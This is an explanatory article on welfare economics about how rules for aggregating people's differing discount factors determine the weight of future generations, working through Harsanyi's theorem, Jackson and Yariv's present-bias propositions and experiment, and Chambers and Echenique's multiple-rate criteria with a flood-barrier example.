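# How aggregation rules determine the weight of future generations in collective welfare objectives

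## Discounting, welfare sums and the question of who is counted

A collective welfare objective combines many people's valuations of possible outcomes into a single quantity, which a planner tries to maximize. Economists use such objectives to judge public investments, climate policy and the use of shared resources. People usually give a benefit less weight the longer they have to wait for it, and they differ a good deal in how much less. Any rule for combining their valuations therefore also determines how much later generations count, often without anyone having chosen that weight. The subject belongs to welfare economics and moral philosophy, and its central results are theorems about which forms a combined objective can take.

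Suppose a town can build a flood barrier that costs every resident one unit of welfare this year and saves ten units for each person living there a century from now. Ann and Ben, who will not live to see the flood, agree about the flood and the cost but discount future welfare differently. Ann multiplies welfare by 0.99 for each year of delay, and Ben multiplies it by 0.95. Over 100 years, Ann's multiplier shrinks to 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and Ben's to 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006. Ann therefore values the benefit at 3.7 units per person and supports the barrier, while Ben values it at 0.06 and opposes it. The small difference in how they treat one year grows into a sixtyfold difference over a century.

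### How one person discounts

A consumption stream is a list of what people consume in each period: c₀ now, c₁ next year, and so on. Utility, written u(c), is a number for the welfare that one period's consumption brings. The discount factor, β, is the number by which a person multiplies welfare for each period of delay, so that the person's discounted utility for the whole stream is

U = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

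The discount rate is the percentage by which value falls per period. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, set it equal to one minus the discount factor, which gives Ben a rate of 5%. Many economists instead divide value by one plus the rate each period, and the two conventions differ more at high rates. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, used the second convention to calculate that, at a 10% rate, a benefit keeps 0.3855 of its value after 10 years, 0.0085 after 50 and 0.00007 after 100. US federal agencies had to use that rate in their cost-benefit analyses at the time.

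Ann and Ben are exponential discounters, so each reduces the weight on welfare by a constant fraction for every year of delay. A hyperbolic discounter applies a weight such as 1/(1 + kt) to welfare t years ahead. With k at 0.05, the first year of delay reduces the weight by about 5%, much as it does for Ben. The hundredth year reduces it by less than 1%, and after a century the weight is still one sixth. The hyperbolic discounter has present bias, meaning greater impatience about trade-offs in the near future than about the same trade-offs further off. Present bias depends on how the discount rate changes with delay, not on how heavily someone discounts the future overall. Ben has no present bias, yet he cares far less about the barrier than the hyperbolic discounter does.

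Real people differ by much more than Ann and Ben do. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reports two large surveys. Falk and colleagues measured the patience of 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that 86.5% of the variation was between people in the same country. Wang and colleagues surveyed about 7,000 students in 53 countries. The median country's annual discount rate was 100%, meaning a payment next year counted half as much as one today. Australia had the lowest rate, 14%, and Bosnia and Herzegovina the highest, 1,567%.

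Survey rates like these come from questions about money, and discounting money is not the same as discounting welfare. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, illustrated the difference with a loan. Someone who can borrow and lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can exchange one for the other, so their discount rate for money is r. Their rate for utility may differ, since an extra pound brings less utility to a person who will be spending more by then. Pure time preference means counting welfare for less merely because it comes later. A planner with no pure time preference can still discount goods on the ground that later people will be richer, and economists combine the two reasons in the Ramsey formula. Broome, in *Discounting the Future*, asks whether public authorities should discount future goods, and notes that economists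 typically do so while many philosophers object. Some of this disagreement disappears once both sides specify whether they mean goods or welfare.

The choice of discount rate matters for policy. Feng and Ke note that the Stern review of climate change used a pure rate of time preference near zero and called for strong, immediate action, and that William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion does not hold at a market discount rate.

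### From many valuations to one

The usual way to combine Ann's and Ben's valuations is a weighted utilitarian objective: multiply each person's discounted utility by a fixed weight and add the results. If each gets a weight of one half, a unit of welfare 100 years ahead counts for the average of 0.37 and 0.006, about 0.19 of a unit today. That figure is the collective discount weight at 100 years. Ten units saved are then worth 1.9 units now, and the town builds. (Such a sum turns out to have present bias even though neither Ann nor Ben has any.)

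The best-known argument for adding individual valuations, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises. First, each individual ranks risky options according to the axioms of expected utility. This means that the ranking is complete and transitive, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Second, the collective ranking obeys the same axioms. Third, unanimity holds, so that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the collective does too. It follows that the collective's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, with no negative weights.

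By unanimity, the collective must rank two gambles equally if they give every person the same expected utility, so its valuation can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two options, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two. The same is true of the collective's, because it follows the same axioms. A function of the list that preserves every such mixture must be linear, that is, a weighted sum. If the options are consumption streams, and each person's discounted utility also describes that person's choices under risk, the collective's valuation is a weighted sum of discounted utilities, like the town's.

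Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Expected-utility numbers have no natural unit. Multiplying all of Ben's by ten leaves the preferences they describe unchanged but gives him ten times the influence in an unadjusted sum. Somebody has to choose a common scale and then the weights, and Ann's and Ben's preferences don't settle either choice. In the town, these choices determine whether the barrier passes. On the scale used so far, it passes if Ann has more than about 26% of the total weight and fails if she has less.

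A planner could also apply each citizen's discount factor only to what that citizen receives. Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals' Time Preferences*, find that discounting people's benefits and costs by their own factors gives substantially different results from the standard practice of using one social rate. This doesn't help with the barrier, because the people who receive the benefit don't have discount factors yet.

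### Whose welfare is in the sum

The theorem also does not specify who belongs on the list of individuals. The people whom the barrier will protect can enter the objective in two ways. Ann and Ben may care about whoever lives in the town in a hundred years, in which case those later residents count exactly as much as the living care about them. Alternatively, the later residents can be put on the list themselves, with their own utilities. The flood would occur in their own lifetimes, so to them the barrier is worth the full ten units.

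Counting future people both through Ann's concern for them and in their own right risks counting them twice. Feng and Ke name Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway among the economists who would exclude living people's altruism towards later generations from the sum. Including all future generations may also make the population infinite. Harsanyi's original theorem covers a finite population, but Feng and Ke extend it to a countably infinite one.

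How people discount their own old age is separate from how a society discounts later generations. Suppose a planner counts every generation's lifetime equally but accepts that people discount their own later years by a factor of 0.96 a year. In any given year, an 80-year-old's welfare then gets about 9% of the weight of a 20-year-old's (0.96⁶⁰), so the planner shifts consumption from the old to the young. Eden (2023) shows that an equitable distribution across age groups is optimal only if the objective discounts the lifetime utilities of future generations at the same rate as individuals discount their own futures. This planner therefore cannot combine equal weights for generations with an equitable distribution across age groups.

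Economists have argued over the two routes for about a century. The older position was that later welfare counts in full. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination. His Cambridge colleague Arthur Pigou thought it irrational and, in Robinson's account, wanted the state to act as trustee for the unborn. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy 2000) quotes and builds on Pigou's argument that a man's impatience is no evidence that the later pleasure is smaller. If he would rather consume this year than next, he goes unsatisfied if he has to wait, but when next year comes he will again prefer to consume at once, and then he can.

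By the 1950s economists had moved from measuring well-being to respecting preferences, and their answer to the question of who is counted changed too. Otto Eckstein in 1957 and Stephen Marglin in 1963 held that only the present public counts. Eckstein saw this as consumer sovereignty applied to public investment. Marglin thought Pigou's view authoritarian because a democratic government had to work from the time preferences its citizens hold. Neither wanted to infer those preferences directly from market behavior. According to Robinson, they believed that people are more patient about collective projects than about private purchases, so the right public discount rate was lower than the private one. In practice this brings their position closer to Pigou's, but only to the extent that living people care about future generations.

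The charge of paternalism has some force when a government overrides a person's view of their own retirement, but much less when other people bear the consequences. Robinson makes this point and also reports John Rawls's argument that the majority's time preference is more open to question because the injured parties are absent from the vote, and that a citizen can think the majority wrong and still be a democrat. Marglin can still claim that a government answers only to its electorate, but that is a claim about who may decide, and it does not follow that the welfare of later people is worth less.

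Ramsey saw a difficulty with counting future generations fully. Without discounting, a family with £500 a year would have to save about £300 under his rule, far more than anyone would normally suggest. He had spoken rather differently in an earlier private after-dinner talk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. There he applied perspective to time as well as to space, so that the world's distant end had a present value of almost nothing. Whether he had changed his mind by 1928 is unclear. Some later economists took the heavy burden on the living as a reason to keep some pure time preference. Derek Parfit replied, as Robinson also reports, that if we believe no generation must sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should say so rather than pretend that future benefits matter less and less.

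### Three properties of choice over time

Planners revisit their decisions, and Ramsey noticed that later decisions may conflict with earlier ones if the discount rate depends on how far away the enjoyments are. Suppose every generation has the same preferences and discounts the first fifty years ahead at a higher rate than the years after. Someone in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, because both are more than fifty years away. People alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate and might overturn the 1928 plan. Ramsey concluded that only a constant rate is consistent with the assumption that successive generations share one system of preferences.

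Three different properties are at work here. Let c and d be two consumption streams, and let a be some consumption that comes one year before either of them. Consider three comparisons:

- P: this year, the planner prefers "a, then c" to "a, then d".
- Q: next year, once a is past, the planner prefers c to d.
- R: this year, the planner prefers c to d, with both starting at once.

A planner can rank two streams in three situations: today, with both starting today; today, with both postponed to the same later date; and at that later date, when both start. Stationarity means that the first two rankings agree, so postponing both streams equally leaves their order unchanged. Time consistency means that the second and third agree, so a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps fall due. Time invariance means that the first and third agree, because the planner applies the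 same rule afresh at every date. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) gives the definitions in this general form. Any two of the properties imply the third, as Yoram Halevy had observed in a simpler setting.

None of the three properties implies either of the others. Three planners, adapted from examples in Pakhnin, each have exactly one of them. In year 0, all three planners approve a project that will reduce welfare by 0.9 units in year 1 and raise it by one unit in year 2. They reconsider the project in year 1.

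| Planner | Weights in year 0 on years 0, 1 and 2 | Weights in year 1 on years 1, 2 and 3 | Decision in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent only | 1, 0.76, 0.722 | 1, 0.95, 0.9025 | Goes ahead |
| Time-invariant only | 1, 0.76, 0.722 | 1, 0.76, 0.722 | Cancels |
| Stationary only | 1, 0.95, 0.9025 | 1, 0.80, 0.64 | Cancels |

The first planner discounts the step from year 0 to year 1 heavily and every later step by a factor of 0.95, and keeps these discounts tied to the same calendar years as time passes. The second always discounts the step from the current year to the next heavily and later steps by 0.95, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The third applies one constant rate to all future years but picks a new rate each year.

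Two much-cited papers by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, from 2014 and 2015, use "time consistency" for a stronger condition than the one defined above, which requires only that the planner keep to the plan. Millner and Heal show that the stronger condition amounts to stationarity and time invariance together. The first planner in the table would fail it, although that planner never abandons a plan. Jackson and Yariv conclude that any non-dictatorial way of combining different discount factors must be time-inconsistent, but they mean that it must violate this stronger condition.

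## Why a weighted sum of people with different discount rates is biased to the present

The town's sum of Ann's and Ben's valuations has present bias, although each of them discounts at a constant rate. The reason is easier to see when the discount rates differ more and the delays are shorter. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, imagine a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who get the same welfare from any given consumption. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 per period and Patience's is 0.8. They consume everything together, and they decide by adding their discounted utilities with equal weights.

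Constantine and Patience can have 10 units of welfare each now or 15 units each next period. Taking the 10 units now is worth 10 + 10 = 20. Waiting is worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, or 19.5 in total, so they take the 10 units. If both options come one period later, the 10 units are worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the 15 units are worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they wait for the 15 units. They would also wait if both options were delayed by any longer time.

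Constantine prefers the earlier option in both choices and Patience prefers the later one, but the sizes of their gains and losses change. In the immediate choice, Constantine loses 2.5 units from waiting and Patience gains 2. When both options are one period further away, Constantine's loss halves to 1.25, while Patience's gain falls by a fifth, to 1.6. Each additional period of delay halves the loss again and reduces the gain by another fifth.

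Constantine and Patience can make both of these comparisons on the same day, so what fails here is stationarity. Whether they also abandon a plan depends on how they decide later. Suppose they plan today to pass up 10 units in period 1 and wait for 15 in period 2. When period 1 arrives, they face the original choice between 10 units at once and 15 a period later. If they add their utilities afresh with equal weights, they get 20 against 19.5 and take the 10. (They would keep to the plan if Patience's weight grew over time in the right proportion, which raises difficulties of its own.)

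People in one household can have different discount factors even if they have similar temperaments. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, point to life expectancy, which in the United States was 82 years for women and 78 for men. American grooms were also, on average, 2.3 years older than their brides. The economist Martin Browning's analysis of Canadian couples suggested that the wife of a 65-year-old man could typically expect to have about 50% more years ahead of her than he did, which gives her more reason to value savings.

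### How the patient gain influence

Any weighted utilitarian objective works in the same way. Write β₁, β₂ and so on for the individual discount factors, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights, which add up to one. If everyone gets the same welfare from a given consumption, the collective discount weight at t periods is

D(t) = w₁β₁ᵗ + w₂β₂ᵗ + … + wₙβₙᵗ

The effective discount factor from one period to the next is D(t + 1) divided by D(t). It is an average of the individual factors, but each person's share in that average changes as t increases. At the start, each person's share is their weight. Each further period multiplies each person's term by their discount factor, so the terms of impatient people shrink fastest and patient people make up a growing share of the total.

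| Periods ahead | Constantine's share | Patience's share | Effective discount factor to the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.650 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 0.685 |
| 2 | 28% | 72% | 0.716 |
| 5 | 9% | 91% | 0.774 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 0.797 |

Waiting for 15 units is better than taking 10 when the effective discount factor is above 10/15, or about 0.667. The factor is below that level only between now and the next period, so the household takes the 10 units only when they are available immediately.

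The effective factor rises towards 0.8, Patience's own factor, and never passes it. The starting weights affect how quickly it rises but not its limit. Even if Patience started with only 1% of the weight, her share would be more than half from the tenth period on.

For Ann and Ben the shift is much slower because their factors are closer together. The town's effective factor rises from 0.97 in the first year to about 0.989 after a century. The present bias here favors later residents. A unit of welfare a century ahead counts for about 0.19 in the town's sum, but only about 0.05 for a planner who applies the first-year factor of 0.97 to every year.

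### The general result

Jackson and Yariv's Proposition 1 shows that a collective objective is present-biased if it is a weighted sum of people's discounted utilities that gives positive weight to at least two people with different discount factors. The proposition assumes that everyone discounts exponentially, evaluates the same stream of consumption, and has the same momentary utility function, which is continuous and increases with consumption. Present bias here means that postponing two options by the same amount of time never makes the group less willing to wait for the later one, and that for some pairs of options it makes the group switch from the earlier to the later.

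The proof comes down to showing that the effective discount factor always rises, which is the same as showing that D(t) × D(t + 2) is greater than D(t + 1)². With two people, multiplying out gives

D(t)D(t + 2) − D(t + 1)² = w₁w₂(β₁β₂)ᵗ(β₁ − β₂)²

The right-hand side is positive if both people have positive weight and different discount factors, and zero otherwise. For a larger group, it is the sum of one such term for every pair of people. None of these terms is negative, so the sum is positive if at least two people with positive weight have different discount factors.

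A rising effective factor makes the group reverse some of its choices. The group takes a smaller amount of consumption if it is available at once, but waits for a larger one if both are far enough away. This happens when the utility of the smaller amount, divided by the utility of the larger, lies between the effective factor for the first period and the one for a later period. Such amounts exist because utility is continuous. In the household, the ratio is 10/15, which lies between 0.650 and 0.685.

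The argument assumes that Constantine and Patience get the same momentary utility from the same consumption. If they didn't, the group's willingness to wait would also depend on what they were consuming, and a single list of collective discount weights could no longer describe it. The assumption that the objective is exactly a sum matters less. Squaring a positive sum, or applying any other increasing transformation to it, doesn't change the ranking of options, so the present bias remains.

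The bias can also arise when individuals are not exponential discounters. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, plot the logarithm of a person's discount weight against delay. An exponential discounter's plot is a straight line, while a present-biased person's is a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. They prove that if people have different discount functions and can be ranked by how strongly their plots bend, the plot of their weighted average discount function bends more than the least biased person's. Such a group is therefore present-biased even if it includes both exponential and hyperbolic discounters.

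The most patient person's dominance over the distant future depends on people discounting at constant rates, which many experiments suggest they don't do. Suppose instead that two people with equal weights discount hyperbolically, placing weights of 1/(1 + 0.05t) and 1/(1 + 0.2t) on welfare t years ahead. At long delays, the more patient person's term stays at about four times the other's, so the less patient person keeps about a fifth of the influence. The pair then discounts roughly as one person would with a hyperbolic constant of 0.08, the harmonic mean of 0.05 and 0.2. Anchugina and colleagues prove this for a single person who is unsure which hyperbolic rate is right, and the algebra is the same when weights on people replace probabilities.

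### From exponential people to a hyperbolic society

With enough variety in a population, the sum can take exactly the forms that economists use to describe individual present bias. Jackson and Yariv consider a very large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with equal weight for everyone. The sum becomes an integral, and the collective discount weight is

D(t) = ∫₀¹ βᵗ dβ = 1/(1 + t)

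This is the hyperbola from the previous section with k equal to 1, although nobody in the population discounts hyperbolically. The effective discount factor is 1/2 for the first period, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third, and it approaches 1 because the population includes people whose factors are arbitrarily close to 1. A person with the population's average factor of 0.5 would give welfare 100 periods ahead a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, whereas the collective weight is 1/101.

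Other distributions give other values of k. Anchugina and colleagues describe a 1998 model by P. D. Sozou in which a person discounts a reward because it might disappear before it arrives. The risk is constant over time, but the person does not know how large it is. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution, in which larger risks are steadily less likely, the person's expected discounting is hyperbolic. The same mathematics applies to a population in which everyone knows their own discount rate. If continuously compounded rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%, the equally weighted sum gives welfare t years ahead a weight of 1/(1 + 0.05t), the same weight the hyperbolic discounter in the previous section gave it.

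A weighted sum of just two kinds of people can produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If people with a discount factor of 0.95 get 80% of the weight and people who care only about the current period get 20%, the collective weights on the first three periods are 1, 0.76 and 0.722. These are the same weights as those of the planner in the previous section's table who satisfied only time invariance. In a related example by Jackson and Yariv, the impetuous people get a fixed amount of satisfaction from consuming anything right now. The sum then includes a fixed loss from delaying the first consumption, with exponential discounting afterwards.

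An economist who fits one discount function to the pooled valuations of people with different discount rates estimates something close to the average of βᵗ, and will find present bias even if every person discounts exponentially. The same can happen when researchers observe a household only through its members' joint spending.

Differences between people cannot explain all the evidence, however. Jackson and Yariv (2012), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite a finding by George Ainslie and Nick Haslam that most people preferred a $100 check today to a $200 check they could cash in two years, but most also preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. An exponential discounter who values money the same way at every date would choose the earlier check both times or the later check both times, so a population of such people would split the same way on both questions. At least some individuals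 must therefore have reversed their own preference. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may also be a collection of motives with different discount factors, in which case the calculation for Constantine and Patience would apply to one person. They cite some neuroscientific work in support, but this explanation of inconsistency remains a conjecture, and their theorems do not depend on it.

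### Whether another additive objective could avoid the bias

Jackson and Yariv credit Stephen Marglin (1963) and Martin Feldstein (1964) with the early observation that it is hard to derive a constant collective discount rate when people discount the future at different rates. Proposition 1 adds that the collective rate must fall over time.

A planner who respects unanimity cannot avoid the bias by giving up the weighted sum and choosing the collective discount weights directly. Jackson and Yariv's Proposition 2 shows this for additively separable objectives, which multiply each period's utility by a number, chosen in any pattern, and add up the results. It assumes that the planner and all the individuals share one momentary utility function, which can take any value, however high or low, and that at least two people have different discount factors. An additively separable objective then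 satisfies unanimity only if it is a weighted sum of the individuals' discounted utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. By Proposition 1, it is therefore either dictatorial, because all the weight belongs to people with a single discount factor, or present-biased.

The example of Constantine and Patience shows how little freedom this leaves a planner in choosing discount weights. Weighting the two people equally gives collective discount weights of 1 now, 0.65 for the next period and 0.445 for the period after. Suppose a planner keeps the 0.65 but raises the last weight to 0.5 out of concern for the later period. The planner then considers a proposal that would reduce each person's welfare by 3.9 units now, raise it by 13 units next period and reduce it by 10 units in the period after.

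- Constantine gains 0.1 on balance (−3.9 + 6.5 − 2.5).
- Patience also gains 0.1 (−3.9 + 10.4 − 6.4).
- By the planner's weights, the change makes things worse by 0.45 (−3.9 + 8.45 − 5).

The planner therefore blocks a change that both people want. The same happens if the weight is below 0.445, but with a proposal that raises welfare in the periods where the first lowered it and lowers welfare where the first raised it. If the next period has a weight of 0.65, the planner must give the following period a weight of exactly 0.445 to avoid ever overruling both people.

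The general proof treats each person's discount weights as a list of numbers. If the planner's list is not a combination of the individual lists with non-negative weights, some change in welfare raises everyone's discounted total while lowering the planner's. Because the proof assumes that utility can take any value, some pair of consumption streams produces this change. The reasoning resembles the argument for Harsanyi's theorem, but it uses sums over periods instead of mixtures of gambles.

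In a group with two different discount factors, choosing how much next year counts also determines how much every later year counts. If a planner for Constantine and Patience gives next year a weight of 0.65, the third period must get 0.3185 and the tenth about 0.054. The planner has one more number to choose for each additional discount factor in the group.

Proposition 2 also limits the weight of later people, because a weighted average of individual discount weights cannot exceed the largest of them. If only Ann and Ben count, no additive objective that respects unanimity can value a unit of welfare a century from now at more than Ann's 0.37. A planner who believes that the later residents deserve more weight has to count those residents too, overrule Ann and Ben on some matters where they agree, or use an objective that isn't additive.

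Proposition 2 does not cover non-additive objectives, such as the minimum of people's discounted utilities. The impossibility result mentioned earlier from *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015) covers these, because it applies to any collective utility function that respects unanimity.

### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment to see how people decide on behalf of others whose discount factors differ. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. Their choices did not affect their own earnings. After each round, a computer paired the subjects at random and gave each one a place in their partner's group, so the partner's choice determined what they earned. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

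The experimenters created the discount factors with exchange rates for colored tokens. A blue token stood for consumption now and was worth one cent to everybody. A red token stood for consumption one period later, and a grey token for consumption two periods later. A subject assigned a discount factor of 0.9 would get 0.9 cents for a red token and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In the main sessions, though, subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. In separate control sessions, subjects saw the tokens and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

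One pair of choices involved a member with a factor of 0.2 and a member with a factor of 0.9. The third member received 80 cents whatever the subject chose.

| Option | Payoff to member with factor 0.2 | Payoff to member with factor 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice: 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| Immediate choice: 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| Delayed choice: 105 tokens one period later | 21 | 95 | 116 |
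| Delayed choice: 160 tokens two periods later | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A subject who wants the largest total picks the 105 tokens in the immediate choice and the 160 tokens in the delayed one. More than a third of the subjects made this switch.

Across all such pairs, the experimenters classified 75% of the 60 subjects as present-biased and only one subject as time-consistent. The others either switched in the opposite direction or showed a mixture of inconsistencies. If everyone had chosen at random, the chance of classifying at least 75% as present-biased would be on the order of 10⁻²⁸. Jackson and Yariv report the same proportions in their published 2014 paper. The figure for consistency exaggerates how inconsistent the subjects were, because they had to match their choices across the various pairs to be classified as time-consistent, and one careless answer could disqualify them.

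Most subjects cared about inequality as well as the total. Jackson and Yariv fitted each person's choices with a formula that takes the sum of the three payoffs and subtracts some multiple of their standard deviation. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they were pure utilitarians, with no concern for the spread. Most of the others gave inequality a modest weight, but between 15% and 25% of all subjects cared mainly about inequality and very little about the total. The formula matched about 72% of choices when the experimenters assumed that everyone had the same attitude to inequality, and 82% when they fitted each subject separately.

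Dislike of inequality makes the switches harder to interpret. Jackson and Yariv point out that a planner who dislikes inequality could pick the 105 tokens both times in the example above, because that option gives the more equal payoffs in both choices. The planner would then look consistent in this pair for reasons unrelated to time. Subjects who gave inequality the most weight tended to show mixed inconsistencies, while those who gave it a little weight tended to show present bias. The 75% figure therefore reflects attitudes to distribution as well as the effect of adding discounted utilities.

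A more basic limitation is that nobody in the experiment waited for a payoff. The "delayed" payoffs were smaller sums that arrived no later than the others, and subjects in the main sessions saw no mention of delay. A subject who chose the larger total each time would count as present-biased because of the arithmetic behind Proposition 1. The experiment therefore measures how people trade off one person's payoff against another's. It cannot show whether they would grow more impatient as a date approached or abandon a plan, because nobody returned later to reconsider one.

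Jackson and Yariv had good reasons to assign discount factors to their subjects. People's answers about delayed payments may reflect interest rates, limits on borrowing or uncertainty about next month's expenses instead of time preference. Subjects may also be inconsistent about their own rewards, which would be hard to separate from the effect of combining several people's valuations. Assigning the discount factors removes these problems. But everyone whose payoffs were at stake was in the same laboratory, so the experiment leaves out the unborn people who make the flood barrier a hard case.

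## How weights, scaling and averaging rules change the value of the far future

A town can treat Ann and Ben equally in several ways, and its choice strongly affects how much it values the welfare of residents a century from now. A unit of welfare in 100 years is worth 36.6% of a unit today to Ann and 0.6% to Ben. The four methods below combine their valuations, and each would give the same result if Ann and Ben were two equally large groups of residents.

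- Add the discounted utilities with equal weights. The collective discount weight at year 100 is (0.3660 + 0.0059)/2 = 0.186, or 18.6%.
- Scale the utilities before adding them, by multiplying each person's by one minus their discount factor. This is 0.01 for Ann and 0.05 for Ben. A unit of welfare now counts for 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, and a unit in 100 years counts for 0.01 × 0.3660 + 0.05 × 0.0059 = 0.00396. The collective weight is 0.00396/0.06 = 0.066, or 6.6%.
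- Apply the arithmetic mean of the two discount factors, (0.99 + 0.95)/2 = 0.97, to every year. The collective weight is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%.
- Apply the geometric mean of the two factors, √(0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.9698, to every year. The collective weight is 0.9698¹⁰⁰, or 4.7%.

The flood barrier saves ten units for every unit it costs, so it is worth building only if the weight at year 100 is above 10%. The town builds it under the equal-weight sum and rejects it under the other three rules.

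| Rule | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 13.4% |
| Ben alone | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| Equal-weight sum | 75.2% | 34.1% | 18.6% | 6.7% |
| Scaled sum | 65.0% | 16.5% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Arithmetic mean of factors | 73.7% | 21.8% | 4.8% | 0.23% |
| Geometric mean of factors | 73.6% | 21.6% | 4.7% | 0.22% |

Both sums give higher values at 100 years than the two mean factors do, even though only the sums have present bias. The scaled sum is at first the least patient of the four rules, with a first-year factor of about 0.957. It gives welfare less weight than a constant factor of 0.97 does through year 79, but more from year 80 on, and about ten times as much by year 200.

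The difference comes from the order in which the planner averages and compounds. A planner who adds utilities compounds each person's discount factor over the 100 years and then averages the results. Ann's half of that average is worth 18.3%, however impatient Ben is. If the planner averages the factors first and then compounds, Ben's impatience lowers the result in each of the 100 multiplications. Both results shrink towards zero as the delay increases, but the ratio of the compound-first result to the average-first result grows without limit.

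Changing the weights in a sum has a smaller effect. Ann has half the weight in the equal-weight sum and one sixth in the scaled sum. At long delays only her term matters, so the equal-weight value approaches three times the scaled value.

### What scaling makes equal

We cannot tell from Ben's behavior whether to add the scaled or the unscaled numbers, and the same is true of any choice of a common scale. In the unscaled sum, a unit of welfare this year counts the same for Ann as for Ben. But over all years, Ann's weights add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 and Ben's add up to 20, so a permanent gain of one unit a year counts five times as much for Ann. Scaling makes the permanent gain count equally for both, but a unit of welfare this year then counts five times as much for Ben.

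One argument for scaling is that Ann shouldn't have more influence over policy merely because her concern extends further ahead. An argument against it is that it distorts comparisons in the present. If Ann and Ben both have a toothache today that hurts them equally, the scaled sum makes relieving Ben five times as important, and his impatience about next year is a poor reason for that. Whether to scale is therefore a question about fairness between people, not just a choice of units. The answer matters for the barrier, because scaling leaves Ann with about 17% of the weight, and she needs 26% for the barrier to be justified.

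A planner could also make Ann's and Ben's total weights equal over the next century rather than over all time. Year 100 then gets a weight of 9.2%. Making them equal over the current year alone gives the unscaled 18.6% again. Ann's and Ben's preferences give the planner no basis for choosing among these horizons.

Economists often avoid the issue by assuming that everyone has the same utility function. *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects* (2025) relies on this assumption, which also removes any problem of unequal outcomes.

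### Planning without choosing one rate

Chambers and Echenique, in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, consider a planner who faces a set of discount factors, which may belong to citizens or expert advisers. They compare three criteria for ranking streams of welfare.

Under the agreement criterion, the planner ranks one stream above another only if it has the higher discounted value at every discount factor in the set. This leaves many pairs of streams unranked. Ann supports a barrier if it saves more than 2.7 units for each unit of cost, but Ben requires more than 169, so the planner cannot rank building against not building when the saving falls between those figures. Chambers and Echenique note that such gaps favor the status quo.

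Exponential discounters with different discount factors can still agree on more comparisons than one might expect. Take a project that yields one unit now, loses two units next year and yields one unit the year after. At a discount factor β it is worth 1 − 2β + β² = (1 − β)², which is never negative, so no exponential discounter would object to it, however patient. In *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (2020), Chambers and Echenique describe every comparison on which all discounters with factors in a given interval agree.

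The town's sums use a weighted average as their criterion. Martin Weitzman's gamma discounting does too, averaging economists' opinions about the right discount rate.

Under the most pessimistic criterion, the planner values a stream x₀, x₁, x₂, … at the lowest figure that any factor in the set gives it:

V = min (1 − β)(x₀ + βx₁ + β²x₂ + …)

Scaling by 1 − β ensures that a constant stream has the same value under every discount factor. Without it, a steady 10 units a year would be worth 1,000 to Ann and 200 to Ben, so Ben's valuation would nearly always be the lowest for a town with a comfortable level of welfare.

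Suppose the town's welfare is constant except for the effects of the flood and of building the barrier. Leaving the town unprotected means losing ten units in 100 years, which is worth −0.037 to Ann and −0.003 to Ben on the scaled valuation. Building means losing one unit now, which is worth −0.01 to Ann and −0.05 to Ben. The planner compares the lowest valuation of each option, −0.037 and −0.05, and doesn't build. But if the barrier already stood and the town could gain one unit per person now by demolishing it, the planner would keep it, because demolition is worth −0.027 to Ann and keeping the barrier is worth zero. In this case, the planner's caution favors the status quo rather than the present.

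### The conditions that separate the three criteria

Chambers and Echenique derive each criterion from a list of axioms, some of them technical. Three conditions do most of the work of separating the criteria:

- Completeness: the planner can rank any two streams.
- Translation invariance: adding the same stream to both options never changes their order.
- Postponement: if a project is better than a level status quo today, it is still better when the planner keeps the status quo for a while and then starts the project.

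| Criterion | Completeness | Translation invariance | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at every rate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted average | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most pessimistic rate | Yes | Only if the added stream is level | Yes |

A planner who wanted a complete ranking that also satisfied translation invariance and postponement in full would have to use a single discount factor. Those two conditions, together with the more technical axioms, lead to the agreement criterion. Any two different discount factors rank some pair of streams differently, so the criterion's ranking can be complete only if the set contains just one factor.

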